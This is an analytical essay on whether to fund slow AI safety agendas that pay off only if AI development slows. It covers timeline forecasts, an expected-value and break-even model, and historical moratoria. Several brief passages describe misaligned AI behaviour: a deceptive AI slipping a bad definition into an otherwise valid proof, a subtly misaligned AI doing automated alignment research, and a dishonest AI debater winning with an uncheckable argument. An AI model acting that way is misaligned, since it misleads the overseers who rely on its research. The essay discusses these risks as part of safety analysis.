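# Valuing safety research that pays off only if AI development slows down

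## Research that needs more time than forecasts allow

AI safety research is the study of how to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm. A central part is AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, even once the systems are too capable for people to check their work. In much of this research, a team finds a fault in a current model, tries a fix and publishes the result within months. But a new mathematical theory may need a decade or more, and a plan that starts with genetics may need a generation. If AI that outperforms people at everything arrives in three years, these slower projects will probably finish too late to help, unless something delays the AI.

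Frontier models are the most capable AI systems at a given time, and a few companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, build most of them. These models improve mainly because companies use more training compute, the amount of calculation that goes into training a model, and because researchers find methods that yield a more capable model from the same compute, which is called algorithmic progress. Until recently, people did nearly all of that research. AI systems now do a growing share of it, and this automation of AI research could accelerate progress further, since better AI systems would speed up the development of even better ones.

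### How soon forecasters expect advanced AI

A timeline forecast is an estimate of when AI will reach some defined level of ability. Forecasters usually assign probabilities to many possible dates and then quote the median, the date by which they think AI is as likely as not to have reached that level.

In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, for example, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, forecast when an "Automated Coder" will arrive. This is an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Their favourite method starts from uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up engineers at the leading companies. They estimate how long (uplift − 1) takes to double, and extend that trend until it reaches the level they expect of an Automated Coder. A hypothetical uplift of 1.5 would become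 2 after one doubling, 3 after two and 5 after three.

Forecasts of this kind can change a lot in a short time. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, reported that Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in about three months. The group revised its forecasts again in November, after the independent evaluator METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, mostly thanks to AI. Even the most aggressive version of the group's model had given less than a 4% chance of an AI-driven speed-up that large by November. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, now expect a "Superhuman AI Researcher" in 2027, roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human team working without AI.

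Many other forecasts concern superintelligence, which usually means AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field. Paul Christiano, who helped to develop the training of AI on human feedback, gives one of the shorter forecasts. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, Christiano sees a one in three chance that, without a slowdown, superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government will exist within a year. Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist of the alignment research organisation Resolution, told 80,000 Hours, which publishes a podcast on AI, that the single most likely outcome is superintelligence within two to three years. According to Reed, who recorded the interview in June 2026, Irving also takes seriously the possibility that it will take ten to twenty years, and hopes it does.

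Earlier in 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. By November, in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026), he expected it by 2030 and thought 2027 plausible. Two weeks later, in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), he hosted a discussion between Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind whose median for full automation is 2040. The two are closer than that date suggests, since Erdil gives about a 20% chance of AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo puts it above 50%.

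Erdil and Patel disagree mainly about a feedback loop called the software-only singularity. In this loop, AI systems take over AI research, find ways to get more out of the same computers and data, and so produce better AI researchers, which repeat the process faster. If the loop ran for long enough, ten years of progress might fit into six months. Erdil (2025) argued in *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* that it would probably stall, because researchers need a lot of computing power to test new ideas and many of the important ideas only work at large scale. Patel finds rapid progress more plausible, because AI companies care mostly about whether a method works, and current AI systems are already extremely good at working through well-defined problems, as their recent results in mathematics show.

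METR's estimate is strong evidence that AI already speeds up AI research, but it doesn't settle this dispute because it concerns a company that keeps adding computers. Erdil questions how far progress can go with a roughly fixed stock of computers.

### Three kinds of slow research

Even Erdil's median forecast leaves only about 14 years, and some research plans need longer. A pause-contingent agenda is a research programme that gets most of its value from worlds where AI development slows down, whether or not the slowdown is a deliberate pause.

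The search for a mathematical theory of agency, or "agent foundations", is one example. An agent is anything that chooses actions to pursue goals. *My research agenda in agent foundations* compares the hoped-for theory with Newton's laws, which let people answer questions about how objects move. Researchers already have a good model of one idealised case, Marcus Hutter's AIXI. At each step, the agent picks an action based on everything that has happened so far, and the environment returns an observation and a reward. The agent is outside its environment, like a person playing a video game.

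Real AI systems are part of the world they act on, and *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes problems that follow from this. For instance, an agent that searches for good plans may create sub-processes with their own goals, and must then keep those sub-processes weak, contained or aligned with its own goals. This work may take many years because researchers still lack the right basic concepts, and sciences have often needed decades to develop such concepts.

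The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, began to focus on agent foundations in 2013. In January 2024, it announced that it would now put policy and public communication first (MIRI, 2024). It had become more doubtful that technical alignment research would succeed in time unless policy gave the field more years. One commenter on the announcement disagreed and thought researchers might solve the problem within ten years or much sooner, since conceptual breakthroughs such as special relativity can arrive suddenly after long confusion. That is possible, though ten years is more than most of the forecasts above allow.

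Another example is the attempt to prove that alignment methods work. AI companies plan to rely partly on scalable oversight, in which AI systems help supervise AI systems that people can no longer judge unaided. In one version, two AI systems debate a question in front of a human judge. Irving says that nobody can yet prove that such methods would work reliably, even in a toy setting. Beth Barnes, then at OpenAI, found one obstacle while running debates between people about physics problems. A dishonest debater could win with a long, complicated argument containing an error that neither side could locate, because the judge heard a plausible case and no rebuttal. Barnes had found and fixed other flaws quickly but got stuck on this one. Researchers have known of several such obstacles for five to eight years and still have no good solution to the one Barnes found, so guarantees may take many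 years.

This agenda depends less clearly on a pause than the other two do. Computers can check proofs, so Irving hopes that AI systems will do much of the theoretical work, and Resolution is betting heavily on that.

Raising human intelligence is the slowest of these plans. Its supporters think that alignment may be too hard for people as they are now, and that more intelligent people would have a better chance of solving it or finding another way to avoid disaster. One route is reprogenetics, which means using genetic technology to influence the traits of future children. It may take many years because the children have to grow up before they can contribute. *The Biosingularity Alignment Problem Seems Harder than AI Alignment* (2025) puts wide deployment 15 to 30 years away, with at least another 20 years before the children make meaningful contributions to science, for a total of at least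 35 to 50 years.

*Isn't AGI coming too soon for reprogenetics to help?*, a 2026 defence of this work, concedes that it is "almost totally useless" if human-level general AI that can improve itself comes within 15 years. Methods for adults would avoid the wait for children to grow up, but the author expects them to take decades too. Each experiment would last months or years, and researchers would need its results to design the next one, so the work requires serial time, meaning calendar time that extra staff cannot replace.

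The author also doubts that anyone should be very confident in short timelines, arguing that current AI systems mostly reproduce skills from human data. That argument looks weaker now that AI systems have solved problems that leading mathematicians had worked on for decades. But the case for the agenda doesn't depend entirely on that argument, because according to *New cause area*, the main plausible hope if timelines are short would be a pause, delay or slowdown.

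### What could slow AI down

A slowdown is any event or policy that makes advanced AI arrive later than it otherwise would. It could have at least five causes, which differ in how likely they are, how long they would delay AI and which research they would help.

A coordinated halt is an agreement between the leading states to stop or cap frontier AI development. MIRI wants one that lasts until scientists understand these systems far better and can keep them out of malicious or careless hands. MIRI (2024) considered an extinction-level catastrophe extremely likely unless governments worked together internationally to suspend frontier research. Irving also favours a treaty, which he thinks would need audits and inspections and would affect some companies more than others.

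A regulatory brake is a national law or regulation that slows frontier development in one country. It could be as modest as the pause Irving describes, in which a company close to training a very dangerous model stops for at least a few months and shifts resources from capabilities to safety. A government could impose such a pause without waiting for a treaty.

Company pacing means that AI companies delay the training, use or release of models, alone or together. Irving says company leaders want to slow down only if others do too. Deliberate slowdowns can also follow one another. Lifland and colleagues, for example, would ideally like an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement.

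The remaining two causes of a slowdown don't require anyone to decide to slow AI. One is a scaling plateau, in which more computing power and data stop producing large gains in capability. The other is an investment bust, in which investors stop funding AI at the current rate. Dylan Patel, founder of the research firm SemiAnalysis, told Patel (no relation) that AI infrastructure accounted for most of America's economic growth late in 2025. Investment booms like this can end abruptly. Erdil notes that the combined revenue of internet companies doubled every year on average during the 1990s, but that its growth slowed tenfold after the dotcom boom.

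A warning shot is a harmful or alarming AI event, short of catastrophe, that changes what the public or governments will support. It delays AI only by prompting governments to sign a treaty or pass a law, or by prompting companies to hold back. In January 2024, MIRI similarly argued that policy groundwork could prove useful after a major AI disaster. Warning shots don't belong on the list as a sixth cause, because adding the chance of a halt after an accident to the chance of a coordinated halt would count some halts twice.

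Timeline forecasts raise a similar problem. Lifland and colleagues assume "no substantial deliberate slowdown", and Christiano's one-in-three estimate depends on much the same condition. Their short timelines are therefore very little evidence of how likely governments and companies are to intervene. Someone could accept 2027 as the date on the current course and still think a treaty fairly likely. Erdil's case for long timelines differs because he expects AI revenue growth to slow anyway. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, likewise allowed for slower growth in training compute and research staff. Adding the full chance of a plateau or a bust to forecasts like these would again count part of the delay twice.

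A short forecast alone is not enough to dismiss slow research, but that research depends on a slowdown that its supporters mostly cannot control. If a slowdown comes and nobody has made progress on a lasting solution, much of the extra time may go to waste. *Isn't AGI coming too soon for reprogenetics to help?* makes this point with the question "But what is a pause for?" If no slowdown comes, the people and money behind a thirty-year plan will have achieved very little, when they could have gone to work that was useful by 2028. How much effort should go to research that needs a slowdown that may not happen?

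## How to calculate the value of research that needs a slowdown

The usual tool for a choice like this is expected value, an average of the possible results in which likelier results count for more. To calculate it for one research agenda, list the ways AI development could go and give each a probability. Then estimate how much good the agenda would do in each scenario, multiply by that scenario's probability, and add up the products:

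expected value = p₁v₁ + p₂v₂ + … + pₖvₖ

Here p₁ is the probability of the first scenario and v₁ is the good the agenda does in it, compared with a world where nobody did the work. The scenarios must not overlap, and their probabilities must add up to 100%.

In *Broad Timelines* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord applied this to writing a book. A book takes about five years to have a real impact, and Ord put the chance that AI would transform the world before then at 20%. If the book is worthless in that case and fully valuable otherwise, it keeps 80% of its value. Many of the forecasts in the previous section imply a much larger discount. Someone who puts the chance at 60% would count only 40% of the book's value. But as Ord points out, a person's best option is often several times better than the second best, so even a discount that large doesn't always change the choice.

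### Leverage and probability

Leverage is how much good a unit of effort does if a given scenario occurs. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, distinguishes leverage from the scenario's probability in its note *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026). A high-leverage scenario can still deserve little effort if it is unlikely enough.

The estimate of leverage does include other uncertainties, such as whether the research would succeed. To take invented numbers, suppose that in a long slowdown, a programme in agent foundations would raise the chance of a finished theory by 10 percentage points. Suppose also that AI companies would have a 30% chance of using the finished theory, and that using it would lower the risk of an AI catastrophe by 20 percentage points. The programme would then lower the risk by 10% × 30% × 20 = 0.6 percentage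 points. If one unit of good is a reduction of 0.1 percentage points, the programme's leverage in a slowdown is 6.

For work that prevents an AI takeover, Forethought also multiplies the reduction in risk by the value of the future the work would protect. This factor matters if a slowdown would change the kind of future people get, for example by changing which countries lead in AI. The examples below leave it out.

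### The break-even probability

Funders and researchers usually have to choose between agendas. Suppose agenda A is the programme in agent foundations and agenda B looks for faults in current models and fixes them. For now, assume there are only two scenarios: a slowdown long enough for A occurs, with probability p, or it doesn't. Agenda A gains *a* if the slowdown occurs and *r* if not. Agenda B gains *s* if it occurs and *n* if not. A has the higher expected value when

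pa + (1 − p)r > ps + (1 − p)n

Collecting the terms for each scenario gives

p(a − s) > (1 − p)(n − r)

The left side is A's advantage if the slowdown occurs, weighted by the chance that it does. The right side is B's advantage if it doesn't, weighted in the same way. Solving for p gives the break-even probability, above which A is the better choice:

p > (n − r) / (a − s + n − r)

This holds when *a* is greater than *s* and *n* is greater than *r*. If one agenda were better in both scenarios, the choice between them would not depend on *p*.

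Let *a* be 6, as above, and let *r* be 0, so that A achieves nothing without a slowdown. Let B gain 2 without a slowdown and 1 with one. B gains less with a slowdown because fixes for today's models may not work on the models of ten years later, and other people would have time to find the same fixes. The break-even probability is then 2 / (5 + 2) = 2/7, or about 29%, so A can be the better choice even if a slowdown is unlikely. If someone thinks the probability is 10%, though, A is worth 0.6 and B is worth 1.9, so B is better.

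The result depends only on the difference in value between the two agendas in each scenario. A is ahead by 5 in one scenario and B by 2 in the other, so A is worth choosing only if the odds of the first scenario are at least 2 to 5. This helps because people may be able to estimate these differences roughly even if they can't say how much good either agenda does.

### What unfinished research is worth without a slowdown

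The calculation so far assumes that A is useless if advanced AI arrives first, but *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* (Vladimir Nesov, 2025) argues that it often isn't. AI systems may soon do much of the work in alignment research, and even a very incomplete theory gives people something to ask them to develop. Without one, people would have to rely more on the AI's own judgement about what is worth studying. Nesov thinks this applies especially to agent foundations. The argument applies even if there is no real chance that advanced AI will take decades to arrive.

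The value that unfinished research keeps because AI systems can later continue it is its hand-off value. In the formula, it is *r*. Raising *r* from 0 to 1 lowers the break-even probability to 1 / (5 + 1), or 1/6, which is about 17%. At a slowdown probability of 20%, that is enough to change the choice:

| Probability of a slowdown | A, if r = 0 | A, if r = 1 | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.6 | 1.5 | 1.9 |
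| 20% | 1.2 | 2.0 | 1.8 |
| 30% | 1.8 | 2.5 | 1.7 |
| 50% | 3.0 | 3.5 | 1.5 |

The size of *r* depends partly on what people have already written down. *Import AI 478* (Clark, 2026) describes a recent hand-off that went well at Resolution, Irving's organisation. AI agents took a difficult piece of mathematics that may help to explain how AI models generalise, and turned it into a form that a computer can check. This took about a week and cost an estimated $135,000. But the agents worked from a 112-page plan that a researcher had developed with AI help, and the plan closely followed the existing literature, of which agent foundations has much less.

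OpenAI's recent proof about Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces, is closer to what Nesov has in mind. Mathematicians wanted a proof that the theory is well defined. Few people had worked on this because it seemed too difficult to build a career on, according to 4 gravitons' *Yang-Mills Exists* (2026). They had still found suitable axioms for simpler theories and made some progress towards harder ones. *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026) says that the AI built on earlier human work, which the proof does not properly credit. So a small group can make slow progress on a neglected problem and leave work that an AI system can finish, though nobody knows whether the AI would have succeeded without them.

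In the same case, a computer could confirm that the proof was valid, but people had to check that it proved the right thing. The theorem that OpenAI first offered as a test was slightly too weak to establish that the theory was Yang–Mills theory, so Douglas and colleagues wrote stronger tests, which the proof passed. They could do this because physicists have known since 1954 what a Yang–Mills theory is, whereas researchers in agent foundations are still looking for the right concepts. That may be normal. According to First Proof, in which mathematicians test AI on research problems, most modern research consists of working out what the question is, as Anthropic (2026) noted in a roundup. For a hand-off, a precise question and a way to recognise a correct answer may therefore be worth more than a partial answer.

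Even a clearly written agenda can have little hand-off value, because AI systems might have found the same ideas anyway. Researchers at Anthropic asked AI agents to find ways of reducing ten measurable alignment failures, such as deception. The agents' best method for reducing deception worked better than ideas from experienced human researchers and remained effective on a model 4.5 times as large. If AI systems can do this from little more than a benchmark, a few more years of human work on similar problems will add little to *r*. Agent foundations has no such benchmark, so human direction probably matters more there.

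Somebody must also decide to spend computing power on the agenda. In the comments on Nesov's post, one reader argued that AI companies' own AI researchers will ignore any agenda that company leaders don't respect. Another replied that outside researchers can use the publicly available models, which were then close to the best. A third expected companies to keep most of their computing power for their own research once AI could automate it. If the third reader is right, people working on slow agendas should spend some time persuading AI companies that the work matters.

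The remaining problem is whether people can trust the AI's research. *Three types of automated alignment work* (Cotton-Barratt, 2026) distinguishes experiments, conceptual research and direct work to make a particular system more aligned, partly because a subtly misaligned AI could do different amounts of damage in each. Agent foundations is mostly conceptual, and a deceptive AI could give people a flawless proof based on a bad definition, which they might not notice. *Riemann is Good News For Alignment* (Snider, 2026) is more optimistic, because AI became superhuman at some research before it could act with broad autonomy in the real world. That order makes a hand-off more useful, since people can get research help from systems that are less able to take over, but even an AI with little autonomy could put a bad definition into a theory.

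Hand-off value can be negative. One of Nesov's readers worried that a mistaken agenda would entrench bad ideas by steering AI researchers in the wrong direction. If *r* were −1, the break-even probability would rise to about 38%. The same reader guessed that short timelines make long-term research about ten times less useful. For agenda A, that would make *r* 0.6 and the break-even probability about 22%.

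A value of 1 for agent foundations would make it half as useful as agenda B even without a slowdown, so something like 0.6 seems more reasonable. The search for proofs about scalable oversight probably has a higher hand-off value, because researchers can state some of its open problems precisely. Reprogenetics has a hand-off value near the low end, because no AI researcher can quickly produce a generation of adults. But slow biological research may still leave useful data behind. Another reader made this point about ageing, where researchers must follow people for many years and AI systems would benefit if someone had already started.

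### Three mistakes in the calculation

The simplest mistake is to plan as if the slowdown were certain. Someone who does this compares only *a* with *s*, finds that 6 is greater than 1, and chooses A however unlikely the slowdown is. The opposite mistake is to assume there will be no slowdown and compare only *n* with *r*. This is just as bad and may be more common among people who expect AI very soon. Ord compares it to a mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't.

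Another mistake is to count the probability of a slowdown twice. The previous section described two ways to do this when estimating p, but it can also happen when estimating leverage. A researcher might give agent foundations a leverage of only about 2 because a slowdown seems unlikely, and then multiply by the 30% probability of a slowdown. That makes the agenda look about a third as valuable as it is.

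The double count is harder to spot in a calculation based on the yearly chance of advanced AI. *Isn't AGI coming too soon for reprogenetics to help?* considers a project that would make the world safe in 40 years instead of 50. The benefit is the chance that dangerous AI arrives between years 40 and 50. If the chance of arrival is 5% in each year that dangerous AI hasn't yet arrived, the benefit is 0.95⁴⁰ − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 5 percentage points less risk. At 10% a year, it is about 1 point, still a very large benefit for one project.

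But many of the forecasts above are closer to 20% a year, and the same calculation then gives only about a hundredth of a point. Almost all of the benefit comes from scenarios where something keeps the yearly chance low for decades. If there is a 10% chance that a lasting halt starts now and cuts the yearly chance to 2%, that scenario alone would contribute about 0.8 points. This is a good reason to include the halt as a separate scenario, but only if the original yearly figure assumed no halt. Anyone who chose 5% a year because governments might intervene would be counting the halt twice.

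The third mistake is to treat all slowdowns as one event. The probability in the formula must be the probability of a slowdown that is long enough, and of the right kind, for the agenda in question. Suppose there is a 30% chance of some slowdown, made up of a 20% chance of a one-year pause and a 10% chance of a halt that lasts for decades. The break-even probability in the first calculation was 29%, so A seems slightly better. But if A needs decades, a one-year pause helps A no more than no slowdown would. Only the 10% counts, which makes A worth 0.6. B is worth about 1.9, assuming it does as well during a short pause as without one.

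### Playing to your outs

Some supporters of slow research think these calculations miss the point. They argue that if humanity can survive only with a slowdown, people should plan for one however unlikely it is. This is an example of "playing to your outs", an idea that *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs* (Ladish, 2022) brought to AI safety from the card game Magic: The Gathering. An out is a card that would still let a losing player win. A player who is far behind is better off working out which cards are outs and playing as if one of them will come, because a player who tries to limit the damage will almost certainly lose anyway.

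The formula gives the same result under this premise. If nothing helps without a slowdown, *n* and *r* are both zero, so the break-even probability is also zero. A is then better than B at any chance of a slowdown, even 1%. The planner can choose A while still believing that a slowdown probably won't happen, because no choice makes a difference in the worlds without one.

People make that mistake if they use the argument when survival without a slowdown is unlikely but possible. Suppose someone is 80% sure that alignment is impossible without a slowdown. In the remaining 20%, work on current models could be very valuable, perhaps worth 10. The expected value of *n* is then 20% × 10 = 2, as in the first example. Even this fairly pessimistic person should want a slowdown probability of at least 29% before choosing A.

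One commenter on Ladish's post made a similar point about card games. If one of the outs is that the next few turns go better than expected, a player should usually just make the move that is best on average. The equivalent in AI safety is that alignment turns out easier than people feared. *Isn't AGI coming too soon for reprogenetics to help?* describes fast alignment as infeasible, which would put *n* close to zero. Anthropic's results on measurable failures are some evidence against that, although they concern today's models, not superintelligence.

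Ladish also warns against relying on "comfortable improbabilities", his term for unlikely assumptions that people adopt because they make a favourite plan look good. But he thinks it is legitimate to work on something that every successful plan needs, even if the rest of the plan may never come together. Other commenters replied that nobody can count humanity's outs the way a card player counts the outs in a deck. Someone who thinks a slowdown is the only out may have failed to imagine the others. The probabilities of the assumptions also multiply, so a plan that needs a slowdown, a scientific breakthrough and cooperative AI companies, each with a 30% chance given the ones before, has a less than 3% chance of working.

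Even when the argument is sound, research may not be the best use of effort, because people could try to make a slowdown more likely instead. Suppose a slowdown would raise the chance of survival by 50 percentage points. A campaign that made a slowdown 1 percentage point more likely would be worth 5 units, while agenda A, at a slowdown probability of 10%, is worth 0.6. But a slowdown would raise the chance of survival that much only if somebody used the extra time to make advanced AI safe.

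## What past bans and moratoria say about the chance of an AI halt

Valuing this research requires a probability that AI development slows down. The leading states have never halted frontier AI, so an estimate for a coordinated halt has to start from similar past events. Forecasters call these events a reference class, and they use the share that had a given outcome as a first estimate of that outcome's probability in the new case.

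The obvious reference class for an AI halt is earlier attempts to stop a technology that people feared. Researchers disagree about which of the many attempts resemble AI, and the share that succeeded ranges from zero to two-thirds depending on which ones they include.

### Pauses that lasted months or a few years

Recombinant DNA combines genetic material from different species. In the early 1970s, the biochemist Paul Berg was working with DNA from a tumour virus. He put off further experiments after a colleague worried that tumour genes might get into *E. coli*, a laboratory bacterium that also lives in the human gut. But in 1973 other researchers put antibiotic-resistance genes into *E. coli*, and several scientists asked the US National Academy of Sciences to act. In July 1974, Berg and colleagues published a letter calling for a moratorium until an international conference could assess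 the risks.

Many scientists protested the moratorium, but everyone observed it, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. It ended after about seven months, when participants at the February 1975 conference at Asilomar, California, decided, though not unanimously, that the work should continue under strict rules.

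The recombinant DNA moratorium was fairly easy to keep because it was due to end with a conference and nobody was selling products made with the technique yet. Researchers also had a selfish reason to cooperate. *Trust in Science* quotes Berg's later statement that they feared "crippling restrictions" if the public debated the matter first. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for most of this research, issued detailed safety guidelines in 1976. It later loosened them because the early fears had been greatly overstated, as *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences* (Imperiale and Casadevall, 2025) describes.

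In 2014, the US government paused some gain-of-function research, which gives pathogens new abilities, such as spreading more easily. After accidents with anthrax and bird flu at its own laboratories, it stopped new funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous in mammals. NIH's *Funding Pause for Certain Types of Gain-of-Function Research Projects* (2014) allowed exceptions for work that was urgently necessary for public health or national security. The pause stopped 21 projects, but 10 of them later received exemptions, according to Scientific American's *U.S. Lifts Moratorium on Funding Controversial, High-Risk Virus Research*. The pause never applied to privately funded research. After three years and two months, NIH's *Notice Announcing the Removal of the Funding Pause for Gain-of-Function Research Projects* (2017) replaced it with a system for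 reviewing each proposal.

In 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to pause "dangerous" gain-of-function research again, and in 2026 the government stopped funding it altogether, as CIDRAP reported in *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. The new policy rules out seven kinds of experiment, and 40 projects remain on hold, about half of them on tuberculosis, according to the Chinese news site Huxiu (虎嗅网) in *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026). Anyone who in 2018 counted the first pause as a failed three-year stop would have missed its return in a stricter form.

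Unlike these two pauses, the nuclear test moratorium required military rivals to trust each other. In November 1958 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons without a signed agreement while they negotiated a permanent ban, partly because the public was alarmed about radioactive fallout. The Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961, during a crisis over Berlin, and the United States followed two weeks later. The Soviet Union exploded dozens of bombs in about two months, including the most powerful one ever tested. The moratorium had lasted almost three years but did little to hold back the Soviet Union, which had kept preparing to test.

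### Bans that lasted for decades

In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. They could detect such tests from a distance, but they couldn't agree on inspections for underground tests, so the treaty allowed those. The United States later carried out most of its nuclear tests underground. The treaty has lasted more than 60 years and greatly reduced fallout, but it didn't stop anyone from developing better weapons. A 1996 treaty that would ban all nuclear explosions has never entered into force. Even so, for more than 25 years after 1998, only North Korea tested.

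Efforts to stop nuclear weapons from spreading went better than many people expected. President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 countries might have them by the 1970s. Only ten countries have ever acquired them, and South Africa gave its weapons up, according to the RAND report *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024). But the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 let the five leading nuclear states keep their weapons. A coordinated AI halt would require the leaders in AI themselves to stop, which is much harder to negotiate.

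The Biological Weapons Convention did require this of the leaders. It took effect in March 1975, has 188 member states and bans the development of an entire class of weapons. Imperiale and Casadevall point out that no state is documented to have attacked another with biological weapons since then. However, the treaty has no system for checking whether members comply. The Soviet Union, which had helped to draft it, secretly employed tens of thousands of people on biological weapons for nearly two decades afterwards, and Russia's president admitted this only in 1992. So the treaty may have worked as a ban on use, but one of the two countries that mattered most ignored the ban on development, which is the kind of ban an AI halt would be.

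Restraint has also lasted without a treaty. After scientists announced the birth of Dolly, a cloned sheep, in 1997, many countries outlawed human cloning. Negotiations over a binding international ban failed, which Vermeer attributes to ethical disagreements, but nobody is known to have cloned a person.

The record on germline editing, which makes changes to an embryo's DNA that its descendants inherit, is worse. Scientists called for a moratorium in 2015, soon after a precise new editing tool became available. In 2018 a Chinese scientist, He Jiankui, announced the first babies born from edited embryos. Other researchers had known about the project and not stopped it. A court sentenced He Jiankui to three years in prison. Scientists again called for a global moratorium, but this time many leading researchers disagreed, and the World Health Organization instead set out conditions for allowing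 clinical trials.

### Technologies that people could have pursued but didn't

All of these cases began with somebody calling for a stop. AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI might develop, looked for a broader kind of restraint. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* collects cases that meet three conditions: someone could have expected to gain a lot from a technology, they didn't pursue it, and the reason was a concern about harms that wouldn't directly affect them. Its researcher Jeffrey Heninger has investigated three such cases, and AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists rough estimates of what people gave up:

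| Technology | Value forgone | Start of the restraint |
|---|---|---|
| Geoengineering | $1–10 trillion a year by mid-century | 1974 |
| Nuclear power, in some countries | $1–10 billion and 1,000–10,000 lives a year | 1964 |
| Vaccine challenge trials | $1–10 trillion and 100,000–1 million lives during COVID-19 | 1974 |

Geoengineering here means putting reflective particles into the upper atmosphere to cool the planet. Scientists avoided publishing on the subject until 2006, when the prominent atmospheric chemist Paul Crutzen broke the taboo. The number of papers then rose from one or two a year to more than 50 by 2009. But researchers tried twice between 2010 and March 2023 to run outdoor experiments, and both attempts failed, according to AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023). Most climate scientists opposed geoengineering, which made it hard to fund, and small environmental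 groups campaigned against each experiment. Without outdoor tests, governments were unwilling to use the method.

In a challenge trial, researchers deliberately infect volunteers to find out quickly whether a vaccine works. Such trials might have brought forward the COVID-19 vaccines by more than a month, but research ethics boards rarely approve them. They aren't banned, and researchers ran at least 60 between 1970 and 2018.

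Nuclear power is the most interesting of the three for AI because regulation slowed an industry that already existed. Between 1978 and 2013, nobody in the United States began building a reactor that was later completed, although no law banned new reactors. Regulators kept adding safety rules, sometimes while a plant was under construction, and reactors begun in the late 1970s cost nine times as much as those begun in the 1960s.

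The study of nuclear power that AI Impacts published under the same title (2023) estimates what this costs. Americans use about 4 billion megawatt-hours of electricity a year. Suppose that nuclear power replaced coal for 20% of this and that, under better rules, it were $20 cheaper per megawatt-hour. The saving would be

4 billion × 20% × $20 = $16 billion a year

There would also be up to 20,000 fewer deaths a year from air pollution.

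Not everyone thinks the temptation to build nuclear plants was so strong. *let go of the nuclear retrofuture* argues that nuclear power couldn't get much cheaper, while solar power and batteries improved enormously. Regulation may be part of the reason nuclear power stayed expensive, since companies that build few reactors have little chance to learn how to build them cheaply. It's hard to say how much of nuclear power's decline was due to regulation and how much to its underlying costs. France still gets about 70% of its electricity from nuclear power, so this is a precedent for one country slowing a technology through regulation more than for a coordinated halt.

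AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* concludes from these cases that social norms can hold back a valuable technology, especially when enforceable rules support them, and that scientists have the most influence while a field is young. It also says that regulators tend to be cautious because people blame them for approving something harmful but rarely for blocking something good.

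The same post gives a good reason to discount the dollar figures. The benefits of geoengineering would go to the whole world, and a single large country might gain only about $10 billion a year. A drug company would also have captured little of the value of ending the pandemic sooner. People find it easier to forgo something valuable when most of the benefit would go to others, but AI companies expect to keep a good part of the value they create.

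An AI halt may also need to be more complete than the halt on nuclear power. Two nuclear power plants are roughly twice as risky as one, so a policy that keeps most plants from being built prevents most of the harm. If a single powerful AI system could endanger everyone, preventing most such systems would not be enough.

### Do long stops need extraordinary governments?

Some critics of a long AI pause, such as the researcher Matthew Barnett, think it would eventually require a worldwide police state. Heninger (2023), in *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia*, argues that ordinary institutions have managed long pauses on a technology before. Americans built almost no new nuclear plants in the 45 years after 1978 because of heavy regulation, while the rest of the economy kept growing. Someone who learned in 1978 that this would happen might have expected a war or a dictatorship to be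 the cause.

Heninger's explanation is that most innovation in an industry happens in one or a few places. These clusters need skilled people, capital and stable laws, so when regulation destroys one, it usually doesn't reappear in another country. Copying a finished technology is much easier than inventing it, so a few countries can slow everyone down if they act early enough. Countries that still build nuclear plants, for instance, use types of reactor developed before 1970. AI might be easier to regulate in one respect, because only one or a few companies can do the most advanced work at several stages of the chip supply chain.

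He concludes that most of the historical evidence concerns global pauses of about 50 years. Several of his main examples began in the 1970s and he was writing in 2023, so 50 years is how long people had been able to observe them, and many may last much longer. But his list leaves out stops that ended quickly, such as the recombinant DNA moratorium and the nuclear test moratorium. Including these would make the typical stop look shorter.

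The larger problem is that AI Impacts searched for cases of restraint, so its list can't be used to estimate how often restraint succeeds. One commenter on Heninger's essay named some failures: the bans on alcohol, recreational drugs and online piracy, and China's attempt to keep silk production to itself. People can do most of these things in secret and with few resources, which isn't true of building a nuclear reactor.

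Encryption, which the US government tried and failed to control, has more in common with AI. For about two decades the government classified strong encryption as a munition and restricted its export. American companies lost sales to foreign competitors, while the algorithms spread as published research and free software. After a critical report by the National Academies in 1996 and several court cases about free speech, the government dropped most of the restrictions within a few years. But Vermeer thinks the restrictions very likely did limit the spread of strong encryption, even if determined users could still get it.

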